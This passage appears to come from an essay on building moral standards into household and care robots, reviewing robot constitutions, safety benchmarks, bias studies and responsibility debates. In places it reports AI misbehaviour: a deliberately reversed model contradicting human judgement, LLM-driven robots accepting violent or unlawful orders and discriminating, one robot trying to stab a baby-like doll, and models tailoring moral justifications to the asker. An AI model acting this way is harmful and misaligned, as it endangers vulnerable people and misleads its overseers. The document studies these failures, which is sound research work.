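But the robot couldn't work out when to overrule him just by knowing more about his body. Miller accepts that a person's stated wishes should sometimes come first. Someone dying in severe pain may want treatment to stop while the body still works to stay alive, and Miller suggests that people might want AI care systems to respect a living will. A designer who agrees needs a reason from outside physiology to put the body first in the case of anorexia and the person's wishes first in the case of the living will.

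### Choosing which intuitions to copy

Designs based on moral psychology face the same difficulty. Even if researchers found out exactly how people make moral judgements and engineers copied the whole process into a robot, the robot would repeat any mistakes in those judgements. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) warn about the naturalistic fallacy, which here would mean concluding that something is right because people value it. They distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates people, from "anchored" alignment, which is tied to ethical concepts.

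Respess and colleagues say that a care robot must be able to tell an intruder at the door from a neighbour who has heard someone fall. Many people are quicker to suspect a stranger who looks foreign. A robot that copied this bias might let in a neighbour who resembled the family but keep out one who looked foreign, while an old man lay on the floor. If it also copied human disgust, it might be slow to help him after he had soiled himself.

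A sensible designer would copy people's concern for a man who has fallen and leave out their prejudice and disgust. But psychologists find all of these in people, so the designer needs a reason beyond their findings for keeping one and dropping the rest. Choosing the intuitions that are quickest, most confidently held or most common isn't enough, because a prejudice can be all three.

Kuipers says that the purpose of morality is to improve the overall welfare of everyone in society, and that quick rules are useful because nobody has time to calculate welfare in an emergency. By this standard, the robot should let the neighbour in. That answer is reasonable, but the standard comes from utilitarian philosophy, and the psychology mainly helps the robot apply it quickly. The social feedback Kuipers proposes could also work against this standard, because a robot in a prejudiced street could win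 people's trust by sharing their prejudices. Community feedback of the kind Malle and colleagues propose would have the same weakness if the people giving it were prejudiced.

Cecchini and colleagues reply more directly, citing evidence that people in many cultures approve of cooperative behaviour, such as returning favours and dividing resources fairly. They expect people who think morally about AI to look for cooperative solutions. They are probably right about many disputes, but their list of cooperative behaviour also includes helping one's own group, which can disadvantage a neighbour outside it.

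The proposal also relies on experiments to filter out prejudice. For instance, showing participants pictures of admired African Americans can reduce implicit racial bias. The effect needn't last, because researchers only need people to judge fairly while they are taking part. But researchers have to know what counts as bias before they can remove it. Someone who thinks family should always come before strangers might say that an experiment that reduced this preference had removed a sound moral intuition.

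Cecchini and colleagues accept that their method assumes some values from the start. They take respect for human dignity from liberal democracy and basic standards of rationality from science. Their best reply is that no researcher could collect intuitions without assuming anything, since even describing a moral problem means choosing which facts are relevant. Starting from these values makes the proposal less ambitious, because the most basic values no longer come from the experiments, but experiments could still help designers apply those values and see where people will disagree.

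Wallach and Vallor partly avoid the problem, because calling a disposition a virtue already implies that it is good. They still have to decide which dispositions count as virtues. Loyalty, for example, seems less of a virtue in a gangster's driver than in a nurse.

The old man's case would be hard even with dignity as a fixed starting point. A survey might find that most people want a robot to keep their own secrets but to tell them their parents' secrets. A designer would learn a lot about which robots people would buy, but would still have to decide whether the robot should tell the daughter.

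## Moral standards learned from human data and written rules

Engineers usually start with a large model that a company has already trained on human text and images, and rely on what it has learned about right and wrong instead of settling moral questions one at a time. They then correct its mistakes with written rules and further training. Of all the proposals, this approach is the closest to what robot companies now do.

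There is a good case for having AI learn moral standards from human data. People have recorded their moral judgements in laws, novels, advice columns and everyday complaints, and a model trained on all this has seen far more of them than any household could teach it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn some of these judgements. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people can rate a model's moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. Karami and colleagues (2025) could detect moral foundations in a model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, which suggests that a model can form moral concepts without being deliberately taught them.

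Written rules have another advantage: people can read and correct them. If a robot learned cruelty from the family that raised it, nobody could easily find and remove that lesson. But the old man's daughter could read a rule about medicine, object to it, and ask the manufacturer to change it.

### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a robot's model uses when it chooses or checks an action. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and engineers train it on the results. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead apply the rules at the moment of action, by putting the constitution's text before the question they send to the model.

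A robot with a constitution would handle the son's order to put his father's heart pills on a high shelf roughly like this:

1. The robot receives the instruction, an image from its camera, and a description of its situation.
2. Its main model proposes an action, such as lifting the bottle onto the shelf.
3. A separate check combines the constitution, the image, the situation and the proposed action, and asks a model whether the action violates the constitution.
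4. The model answers true or false. It can also give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a better action.
5. If there is no violation, the robot's controller moves the arm. Otherwise the robot refuses, or does the better thing.

In one test by Sermanet and colleagues, a model evaluated an instruction for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identified a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards, and suggested turning the stove off first. The researchers ran many such tests, but they did not build the complete system they recommend, which places a protected "safety brain" between the main model and the robot's body.

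One of their constitutions includes rules to follow instructions carefully, respect other people's property, avoid causing distress, and put human safety first. The son's order breaks at least two of these. But moving the bottle away from a toddler would also cause distress, and refusing to move it would mean disobeying a parent's instruction. A sensible reader sees that safety decides both cases, but the rules don't state this, so the robot still depends on the model's judgement to apply them.

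It also depends on what the robot knows. The two orders could produce nearly identical images of a hand lifting a bottle, and a robot that knew nothing about the quarrel would have little reason to refuse the son.

### Where the rules come from

Sermanet and colleagues derived rules from particular situations, whereas Asimov began with general laws. They took ordinary images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

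This produces thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and raised no ethical conflict.

The next step, auto-amending, deals with exceptions. A model generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to fit, and repeats the process. A robot that obeyed Asimov's First Law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires it to minimize harm. A rule against moving anyone's medicine would need an exception to keep it from a toddler, and perhaps another to stop a patient from taking a second dose by mistake. After ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy.

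Some of the generated rules are odd, such as one that tells the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use, and point out that a healthcare facility might want this rule. They don't propose one constitution for all robots.

### What the scores show

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some questions are based on American hospital records of injuries. In one of these, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline is told to forget the guard. Others are about placing a piece of paper, or a finger, "under this", and the answer depends on an accompanying photograph. A third group contains dilemmas, including one about an AI that must make as many paperclips as possible. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements.

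Sermanet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with different constitutions. They also simulated a corrupted model by reversing what it treated as good and bad, while still requiring it to follow any constitution it was given. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Constitution | Normal model | Reversed model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
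| 128 rules generated from images | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result is the 84.3% in the last row, but most of the improvement comes from the reversed model. With the normal model, the best constitution in the table adds about four points over having none, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. So in ordinary use, most of the score comes from the model's own judgement. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the model without rules, because it was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others were asked only whether the instruction broke a rule.

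Long constitutions help the reversed model because specific rules leave it less to interpret. Even a model with corrupted values can detect whether a robot has left a fenced area. But the winning constitution has nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, which weakens the argument that people can read the rules. A 32-rule version with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a better compromise. Amending rules doesn't always improve them, and ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

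In live trials, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it classified as fragile, and an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a mistake but not the egg, because people disagree about eating animals.

### From recognizing danger to acting safely

A later version of the benchmark includes a case similar to the one with the toddler, in which a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity, and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used 319 written scenarios like this, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with limits on what a particular robot could safely do.

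GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for how an action would change the risk and 66% for how serious the remaining danger would be. Accuracy also fell on the videos, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop, and in 56% of videos its estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was within half a second of the correct time.

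The images with robot limits were harder still. A model might have to point to the objects it could safely lift, given that its arms could carry only 10 kg each. Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples to list the objects and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. They also penalized it for pointing at forbidden objects. The trained model committed fewer violations than any of the major models, so targeted safety training can correct a specific weakness with few examples.

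More recent work deals more directly with what robots do. Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses one model to plan and another to move the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner stopped a humanoid when someone came near and restarted it only once the area was clear.

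*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls this benchmark necessary but insufficient because it doesn't establish what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site. A robot might pass every test and still lack information about whether a particular family has authorized it to handle medicine. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that rule-following tests and yes-or-no judgements can't properly show whether a model understands hazards. It offers 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 that unfold over time.

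Google tested whether people could induce a robot running its next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to do something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports a safety rate of 98.8%, against 73.5% for the previous planner. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%. Both reports show a large improvement, but their figures conflict and come from Google, which makes the robots' software.

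Earlier research by an outside group, Robocurve, found worse results, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Robocurve reported that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of its tests, and that one tried to stab a doll that looked like a baby. The rate rose to 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. This doesn't contradict Google's results, since the robots and tests were different, but it suggests that a robot's moral standards can be useless when it can't see properly.

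Most of these tests are about injury, which is only part of morality. Hospital records include many burns and falls but no broken promises. A robot could do very well on these tests without knowing whether to tell a man's daughter that he has stopped taking his pills.

### Giving models a moral questionnaire

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's values more broadly, using the questionnaire that psychologists designed for Haidt's moral foundations. Some of its 30 items ask how relevant a consideration is to a moral decision, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or conformed to society's traditions. Others are statements to agree or disagree with. The answers give a score from 0 to 5 for each foundation except liberty (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*).

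According to the review in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Abdulhai and colleagues found that larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. But a human-like score may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. The review also cites Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers vary too little and aren't related to one another in the way human answers are. If a person has a high score for authority, a psychologist can make reasonable guesses about their other attitudes, but the same guesses about a model could be wrong.

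The scores also depend on the persona a model is given. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the questionnaire to a range of models, first without a persona and then with various personas. Averaged across the models, one persona raised the scores for authority and sanctity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations. A company that gave its household robot the personality of a loyal butler might therefore change the robot's moral profile without meaning to.

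We have little reason to trust the questionnaire to predict what a model will do. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the principles that models endorsed with their judgements of concrete cases and found mismatches, which they called "moral hypocrisy". Simmons (2022) found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The robot might therefore explain its decision to the son in terms of respect for fathers or fairness, depending on which he seemed to care about more.

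People can have values and still be inconsistent, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a model has no values. But these studies only compare a model's answers with each other. Even if the answers had matched perfectly, a robot's behaviour would still depend on its camera, its planner and any checks its makers had added. A better way to predict whether the robot will hide the pills is to give it many versions of that order and see what it does.

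### Discrimination and dangerous orders

If human writing records people's moral judgements, it also records their prejudices. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested what happens when a robot uses a language model to decide how to treat people. They followed a common method in robotics, in which the robot has a list of options and picks the one the model considers most likely:

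$$l^* = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l \mid i)$$

Here *i* is the description of the situation, *l* is an option, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that option as the next words. For example, the description might end with a robot stating its trust in a blind person, and the options would be low, medium and high. The researchers changed the person described and compared the results.

GPT-3.5 gave low trust to blind, paralysed and "mute" people, and chose a sad or pitying face for several groups of disabled people. The smaller model Mistral 7B chose a sad face for old people and disgust for Muslims, Jews and Christians. It also gave Palestinians, Muslims and Middle Eastern people a probability of at least 0.7 of being a high security risk.

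GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although the words refer to the same people. It seems to have learned the contempt that "Gypsy" often carries. But not every bias favoured dominant groups. When ranking people for rescue, GPT-3.5 gave white and able-bodied people low priority.

Azeem and colleagues also gave models free-form instructions, and every model they tested accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful. One instruction was to take away people's mobility aids, which is similar to putting an old man's pills out of reach.

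The results show that training on a vast amount of human writing isn't enough to make a robot treat people decently. They don't measure how often a current robot would discriminate, because these models are now old and the discrimination tests scored probabilities for words without moving a robot.

A constitution would help more with the dangerous orders than with the prejudice. One of Google's generated constitutions forbids assumptions based on personal bias, but the check covers only one action at a time. A robot that stood slightly further from Jewish visitors, or took slightly longer to trust blind visitors, might never do anything that looked like a violation. Finding the pattern would require comparing how the robot treats many people.

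### Whether the models are "ethically agnostic"

In *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, Morasso bases his charge that foundation models are "ethically agnostic" partly on a distinction between intelligence and wisdom. He thinks intelligence resembles the scientific method, which aims at truth and doesn't tell people how to use what they discover, while wisdom is about choosing well. He takes from Hermann Hesse's novel *Siddhartha* the idea that people can pass on knowledge but not wisdom.

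Calling the models "agnostic" is wrong if the word means that they have learned nothing about morality. Good evidence comes from the reversed model, which, with no constitution, agreed with people only 33.6% of the time, well below chance. It could not have disagreed so consistently without being able to distinguish the answers people would call right.

Morasso could fairly use the same result to support a more interesting version of the charge, that such a model knows what people value without being committed to any of it. The model had much the same knowledge in both conditions, but changing its instructions was enough to make it contradict human judgement. Playing a character can also change a model's questionnaire scores.

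Still, the model isn't neutral, since it sided with human judgement 83.6% of the time without special instructions. Morasso himself mentions research that tracks the goals and values emerging in foundation models during training, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they are fundamentally amoral. His argument that people should be able to override any decision they delegate to a machine is stronger, because even with the best constitution in the table, the normal model was wrong on about one in eight questions.

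Being moved by morality should involve more than giving the right answer. A person who cares about the old man will notice that he has dropped his pills, even when she is busy with something else. She will pick them up even if it makes her late, and whether her employer has told her to act like a nurse or a butler. These are all behaviours, so researchers could test a robot for them without first deciding whether it has feelings.

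The ASIMOV questions mostly don't test for it, because they point the model to a particular scene or instruction and ask it to judge. A constitution used only to check proposed actions has a related limitation. It can stop the robot from hiding the pills, but if the father forgets to take them and nobody says anything, there may be no proposed action to check. Several of Google's generated rules do tell the robot to look for hazards and deal with them, but the main model has to act on those rules, since vetoing its proposals isn't enough.

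Engineers can build in some of this initiative. Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes close, without needing to worry about the person. Engineers could also program a robot to watch for missed doses. With enough of these additions, a robot that only knows what people care about might be hard to distinguish from one that cares, at least in the situations its makers have thought of.

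Other situations would reveal more. Suppose the father has fallen in the garden, the robot is behind schedule with the laundry, and its rules don't mention the garden. A robot with a general concern for him should go outside. One that has only learned to answer questions about safety might finish folding the towels, even though it would say, if asked, that someone should help him. Poor planning or attention could also cause this failure, so a single instance wouldn't show that the robot lacked concern for him. Researchers would need to vary what the robot would have to give up to help, its assigned character and whether anyone had mentioned the danger, and see whether it still went to him.

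## The case for giving robots a different morality

Some critics think engineers should build robots that know what people care about but aren't moved by it, or robots with even less moral capacity, though such robots may seem like unfinished moral agents. A scalpel doesn't need to share the surgeon's values. On this view, robots likewise need only standards that fit the jobs people give them, and people should make the moral decisions themselves.

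### Safe machines and moral machines

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) defines an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without a person's input at that moment, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find that the reasons supporters give for building such machines are all weak. They conclude that companies should stop developing commercial versions until somebody offers better reasons.

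Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. They are responding to some supporters of moral robots, who say such robots are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies, where lives are at stake. A therapy dog could hurt a frail resident of a care home, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. Similarly, an AI system called Corti estimates the risk of a heart attack from a caller's breathing and speech during emergency phone calls. That estimate could save a life, but a human operator decides what to do with it.

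Matthias Scheutz has argued that almost any everyday decision can become morally charged, since a robot might harm somebody by acting or by failing to act. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this argument would apply to too many machines. An internet-connected kettle can leak its owner's data, which can lead to blackmail or a refused mortgage, so by the same reasoning the kettle would need to be a moral agent too.

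Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that moral reasoning is the right way to prevent injuries. Engineers usually make dangerous machines safer by adding a guard or by limiting where people can use them. A lawnmower has a cover over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. The same approach can work for unpredictable machines. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. If a "moral" robot is only one that doesn't injure people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather call it safe. Calling it "moral" could lead owners to believe that it cares about them, which may help sales but is deceptive.

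Their approach would solve part of the problem of the heart pills. If a manufacturer stopped its robot from touching any medicine, the son could not use it to put the pills out of his father's reach. The robot couldn't move pills away from a toddler either, but the parents could do that themselves. The son could still order it to take away his father's phone, glasses or walking stick, or to turn off the heating in his room. AlphaGo is confined to a Go board, whereas people buy a general household robot because it can handle most things in a house. If the manufacturer banned it from touching everything a cruel owner might want to take away, it could hardly tidy a room.

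Preventing immoral use is another reason on van Wynsberghe and Robbins's list, and these orders show why it appeals to people. The cover on a lawnmower doesn't need to detect motives, because the blades would cut a foot whatever the motive. But taking a phone from a bedside table is helpful if it needs charging and cruel if the son wants to stop his father from calling anyone. A safety feature that could tell these apart would need some grasp of cruelty.

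In a joint reply to the critique, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count two kinds of machine as artificial moral agents: implicitly ethical machines, designed to avoid unethical consequences, and explicitly ethical ones, designed to behave ethically. By this definition, a robot with a good enough guard is already a modest sort of moral agent, so the dispute is partly about what to call such a robot. The two sides also disagree about whether a machine should ever weigh moral considerations itself. The order to take the phone suggests that a household robot sometimes has to weigh them, at least well enough to know when to stop and ask someone.

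### Tools that people answer for

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a different reason for keeping morality out of robots. People will own robots and decide what they can do, she argues, so people are responsible for them. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarize her view, robots should remain in the service of people, rather like slaves, and designers should avoid making them moral agents. The ethicists Johnson and Miller similarly want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans".

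Treating the robot as a tool makes it harder for people to shift the blame. If it were a moral agent, the son could say it had agreed to hide the pills, and the manufacturer could say it had made its own decision. If it is a tool, the son hid the pills himself, using the robot as he might have used a stepladder, and the manufacturer sold a machine that let him do it. A tool with no stake in its own survival would also have less reason to resist being switched off than a robot built to value its own body.

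The best reply is that holding the son responsible afterwards may come too late to help the father. A robot is also a more dangerous tool than a stepladder, because it could find the bottle wherever the father kept it and hide it again every day while the son was at work. A human carer asked to do the same might refuse.

Someone who agrees with Bryson could accept that the robot should refuse too. A microwave won't run with its door open, and nobody calls it a moral agent. The robot could likewise refuse cruel orders without being a moral agent, provided that its manufacturer is responsible for when it refuses and when it doesn't. On this reading, Bryson's view is mainly about who is responsible and leaves open how much the robot should understand about morality.

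In the opinion article *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, Küçükuncular (2026) argues that giving a robot better moral reasoning wouldn't settle who is responsible for it. A robot could reason well and still do harm because of its training, its maker's incentives, pressure from users or the limits of its body. An ethics module therefore doesn't close the "responsibility gap", which opens when a learning machine does something that its designers and operators could not reasonably have foreseen. Küçükuncular looks instead to meaningful human control, a family of design requirements that connect a machine's behaviour to human reasons and oversight. For a robot, this includes making sure that somebody can stop it in practice and in time, because a formal right to stop it isn't enough.

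Küçükuncular also infers less from embodied cognition than Cruz does, concluding only that a robot's good behaviour will depend on its body and surroundings, so engineers can't put all of its ethics into one internal part. This inference is safer because it requires no claim about which values the robot will end up with.

Human control is less reassuring if the son is the one in control. The manufacturer could have the robot send doubtful orders to the daughter for approval, but if it sent her thirty a day, she would probably start approving them without reading them.

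If something went wrong, people might well blame her. Bonnefon and colleagues review experiments in which people blamed a self-driving car for a crash more than a human driver for a comparable one. But when a partly automated car and its driver both failed to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blamed the driver most. The evidence comes almost entirely from driving, but if it applies to homes, a company could appoint a human supervisor who had little real control and took most of the blame. The robot's behaviour is tethered to a human only if the supervisor has enough time and information to make a decision.

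### Robots that look as if they care

A humanoid robot wouldn't look like a tool even if everyone agreed that it was one. Küçükuncular uses the term "moral appearance" for the impression of a mind that people get from cues such as gaze, rhythm, closeness and touch. This is separate from moral status, which on this account depends on whether the machine is conscious, so a conscious chatbot would have as good a claim to moral status as a conscious robot. But moral appearance matters even if no machine is conscious. If people will predictably become attached to a robot or defer to it, its makers have duties to tell them what it is and to prevent manipulation and dependence.

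Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* how much a robot's shape may matter. Each of 201 people watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of somebody mistreating a robot. The robot was spider-like, two-legged or humanoid. Viewers were clearly angrier about the treatment of the two-legged and humanoid robots than about that of the spider, and more willing to accept those two as companions. One person who watched the spider lose its legs wrote, "Nothing, its a robot", while viewers of the other two robots wrote about bullying.

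The people in the videos pulled the spider robot apart but kicked and pushed the other robots, so shape may not explain the whole difference. The study also covers only how people react when a robot is the victim, not how they judge a robot's own actions. Still, it suggests that an old man might find it hard to think of the humanoid that brings his tea as a tool like a stepladder.

Moral appearance gives critics a good reason to restrict even a robot with excellent moral views. Küçükuncular points out that a norm that seems like bureaucracy in software can feel like correction or coercion when a robot enforces it. Suppose the robot rightly believes the father should eat less salt. He can ignore a note on the fridge more easily than a humanoid standing in front of the cupboard. A robot may also be wrong, since it may have learned bad norms from people.

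A defender of shared morality can reply that people already restrict one another in this way. A nurse may think that a patient should leave his wife, but she shouldn't say so while changing his dressing, and an interpreter shouldn't improve a witness's answers. They share everyone else's morality, but their jobs limit how they may act on it, for reasons that other people can understand and mostly accept. A robot's role could be even narrower, because the robot is strong, its maker may have sold thousands of copies, and nobody can punish it.

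Rules for a role also help answer the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's objection that trying to build moral machines is pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program into them. Such rules need much less agreement. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept that a care robot shouldn't take away a patient's medicine because a relative is angry with him, even if they gave different reasons.

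### What people expect robots to do

Experiments on robot morality can measure at least three things that are easy to confuse: what people think a robot should do, how much they blame it for what it did, or how much they trust it. Someone might think a robot ought to act, blame it only a little for failing to, and still not trust it enough to have it at home.

The best-known experiments use a version of the trolley problem. In 2015, Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human repairman or a robot that could divert a runaway rail car to save several people, at the cost of killing one. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarizes this research and reports that participants blamed the human more than the robot for sacrificing the one person, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. Later studies consistently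 found the extra blame for robots that did nothing, and in 2021 Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found the same pattern in Japan. The difference in blame for making the sacrifice was less consistent across studies and often small.

Reviewers describe the results a little differently. Starr and colleagues say that people in the 2015 study blamed both the human and the robot more for diverting the car than for leaving it alone. Bonnefon and colleagues, who cite the 2015 and 2021 studies together, say that this pattern holds for humans but disappears or even reverses for machines. A 2016 follow-up, in which people saw what the machine looked like, may help explain the variation. People blamed only mechanical-looking robots more for inaction than for action. They judged humanoid robots, and AI systems without bodies, more as they judged humans. A company could therefore change how much people blame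 its robot by altering the robot's appearance.

These findings concern blame. When researchers asked instead what the human or robot should do, participants gave similar answers for both and expected both to save the larger group. So people seem to apply much the same norm to humans and robots, but blame a human less when he can't bring himself to follow it. Starr and colleagues suggest that observers understand how hard it would be for a person to kill an innocent miner, and partly excuse him for refusing.

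### Robots that give moral advice

Starr and colleagues then tested whether the same is true of advice. They recruited 555 people online to read about a repairman in a coal mine. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners, and he can save them by switching it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant what to do. The assistant was human for some participants and a robot for others, and advised him either to switch the train or not to. After exclusions, each of the four versions had 71 to 77 participants.

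| Assistant and advice | Blame (0–10) | Trust in ability (0–7) | Liking (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, switch | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Robot, switch | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Human, don't switch | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Robot, don't switch | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Participants blamed robot assistants more than human ones overall, and the gap was widest when the assistant advised the repairman not to switch the train. The statistical evidence was inconclusive on whether they blamed the robot more for that advice than for the opposite advice. They trusted and liked both human and robot assistants more for recommending the switch. Human advisers did not get the sympathy that people give to humans who have to act, perhaps because recommending a terrible choice is easier than carrying it out.

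The results for trust depend on the kind of trust measured. The robot that recommended switching earned the highest score for ability (being capable and reliable). But on moral trust (being ethical and sincere), robots averaged 3.7 out of 7 and humans 4.5, and the advice made little difference to this gap. People may think a robot reliably gives the right answer without thinking it means well.

Of the 370 people who read about a robot, about 144 (38.9%) said that a robot was not a meaningful target of blame, much as Bryson might. The researchers left them out of the analysis. This makes sense if the aim is to compare amounts of blame, but it means that the figures describe only people who were willing to blame a robot.

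People also seem to apply different standards to their own behaviour towards machines. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a trust game in which one player takes a risk by trusting another, who can then reward or exploit that trust. Participants expected machines to cooperate as much as humans, yet only 34% rewarded a machine's trust, compared with 75% who rewarded a human's. In another game, people who could share money gave 39% of it to a human partner and 16% to a machine. They may have thought that a machine has no use for money. Even so, the results fit the idea that people want robots to treat them well but feel little obligation in return.

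### Whether a robot without moral reactions would seem "off"

These experiments also bear on Cruz's claim that an AI without bodily moral reactions such as disgust would seem "off", and that people might not count it as intelligent. He allows that simulated reactions might be enough. People could find a robot strange without thinking it unintelligent, or the reverse.

The best evidence comes from *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), which reports nine experiments with about 3,900 participants in total. In one, 695 people in the UK read that experts had rated an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then gave their own ratings. They rated the moral agents as more intelligent than the immoral ones, and the intelligent agents as more moral than the unintelligent ones.

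This supports Cruz to some extent, since an AI seemed less intelligent when people heard that it was immoral. But immorality lowered ratings of Tom's intelligence more than OmegaAI's. In a second experiment, with 739 people, however, ratings of intelligence rose more for the AI than for the human when a scientific breakthrough suddenly made the agent much more moral. People do seem to connect morality with intelligence in machines, but it isn't clear whether they do so more or less than in humans.

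Neither experiment quite tests the claim. Myers and Everett defined morality as caring about others, avoiding harm, and making good decisions. A robot could make good decisions without feeling anything like disgust, but no participant in these studies met or read about such a robot.

The advice experiment comes a little closer. A robot that calmly recommends killing one miner to save four lacks, or at least doesn't show, the reluctance that many people would feel. If this made the robot seem stupid, its ability score should have been lower, but it was the highest in the study. Participants did place less moral trust in robots than in humans, which fits Cruz's idea that robots would seem "off". But they did so whichever advice the robots gave, so they may just have doubted that any robot could be sincere. So far, the claim about strangeness has weak support. The claim about intelligence holds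 for machines that people think are immoral, but no one has shown that it holds for machines that merely lack our reactions.

More worryingly, another experiment by Myers and Everett suggests that people might not notice if a robot didn't care. The researchers told 353 people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, much as Bostrom does. Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to understand morality better, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to be more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair, which doesn't follow. When 362 other people read that the intelligence of an AI or a man had suddenly increased, they trusted the AI much more than before, but not the man.

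Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and warn that a capable model without that training doesn't show the same agreement. People who trust a model because it is capable may therefore be right about that model for the wrong reason, and could be badly wrong about the next one. If the father's robot folds his shirts perfectly and talks sensibly about ethics, he may conclude that it would never hide his pills. Cruz expects a robot without moral concern to seem strange, but a capable one might seem trustworthy until the son ordered it to hide them.

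### Broad understanding and narrow permissions

People might want robots to understand human morality but to act under narrower rules than humans do. None of these experiments asked them directly, but such robots might satisfy two attitudes that people have shown. People gave similar answers about what humans and robots should do, and Bonnefon and colleagues report that people are often uncomfortable with letting machines make moral decisions.

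Engineers would then have to design the robot's understanding and its permissions separately. One rule might forbid it to put a person's medicine, phone or walking stick beyond that person's reach, unless the person asks or a child is in danger. The robot would need broad moral understanding to apply this rule well. If the son told it to charge his father's phone in the garage every evening, it should be able to suspect that he wanted to keep the phone from his father. It could then refuse and tell the daughter. It would not lecture the son or hold him back by the arm, even if a human carer might be justified in doing so.

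Narrow rules leave gaps. Suppose the son puts the pills on the high shelf himself and tells the robot to leave them there, and the father asks it to get them down. A rule against hiding medicine doesn't cover this. The designer could add a rule that people have the final say over their own prescriptions, but that rule would fail if the father were confused and asked for a second dose. In cases nobody has foreseen, the robot would have to contact a person, and quickly if the father needed the pills that evening.

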